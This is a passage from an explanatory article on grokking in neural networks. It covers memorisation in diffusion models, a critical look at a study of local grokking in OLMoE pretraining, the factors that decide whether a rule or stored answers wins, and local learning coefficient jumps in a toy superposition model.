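Diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, seem to behave similarly. Gibson and colleagues cite work in which these models generalise early and memorise their training data later, at a time that depends on the size of the dataset. If the dataset is larger than a threshold that depends on the model, the late memorising disappears. Stopping training early can therefore prevent a diffusion model from copying its training data, but would leave a network that groks with only memorised answers.

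### Local grokking in language-model training

Although language models usually see each text only about once, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* reports "local" grokking, in which the model shifts from memorising to generalising at different times for different groups of data. The paper uses ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts.

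The study grouped training texts by the checkpoint from which their loss stayed low and stable. It grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model, after light fine-tuning to follow instructions, always answered them correctly. It then paired each group of texts with the most similar group of questions. In the four mathematics pairs it shows, accuracy on the questions jumped well after the loss on the texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts whose loss levelled off later.

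Much of this pattern comes from how the texts and questions were selected. Texts chosen because their loss has settled by a certain checkpoint must have a flat loss afterwards, and questions chosen because their answers become correct at a later checkpoint must show a jump there. The delay between the two is informative only if the texts and questions involve the same kind of skill, and similar wording is weak evidence that they do.

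The study's "memorised" texts may not be memorised. The study acknowledges that the loss on a text can settle before the model has trained on it, because the model has learned from similar text.

The study offers better evidence that the model keeps changing after the loss has levelled off. Similar texts took increasingly similar routes through the experts, and this similarity correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, with absolute correlations of at least 0.92. But this result comes from at most ten checkpoints of one run, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. None of the results show a general rule replacing memorised text, as happens during cleanup in modular addition.

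### What decides the order

Two factors explain most of these cases: which solution the network learns faster, and which one eventually gives the lower sum of training loss and weight-decay penalty.

| Learned faster | Lower total in the end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Rule | Grokking |
| Rule | Stored answers | A general solution that later disappears |
| Rule | Rule | Immediate generalisation |
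| Stored answers | Stored answers | Memorising throughout |

Larger datasets take longer to memorise and require larger weights to store, while a general rule requires weights of about the same size however many examples there are. Enough data therefore removes the delay in grokking and stops a general solution from disappearing. A larger model, by contrast, memorises a given dataset faster.

A network does not always learn the better solution. Gibson and colleagues point out that once one circuit predicts well, the gradient for the other shrinks. A small early lead can therefore keep the slower circuit from forming, at least within an ordinary training run. The two solutions can also coexist, as in an image classifier that learns the shared patterns of a class and then memorises the wrong labels that fit no pattern.

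A network may move to the solution with the higher local learning coefficient (LLC) if that solution has a lower loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a tiny network that compresses six features into two dimensions. Each time the network's loss dropped suddenly, its LLC estimate jumped. In one such change, the theoretical LLC rises from 7 to 8.5 as the loss falls from 0.069 to 0.048.

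In those networks, the test loss fell along with the training loss, so the rising LLC reflected a better general solution. A network that replaces a rule with stored answers could produce a similar rise in the LLC. Only the test loss would distinguish the two cases.
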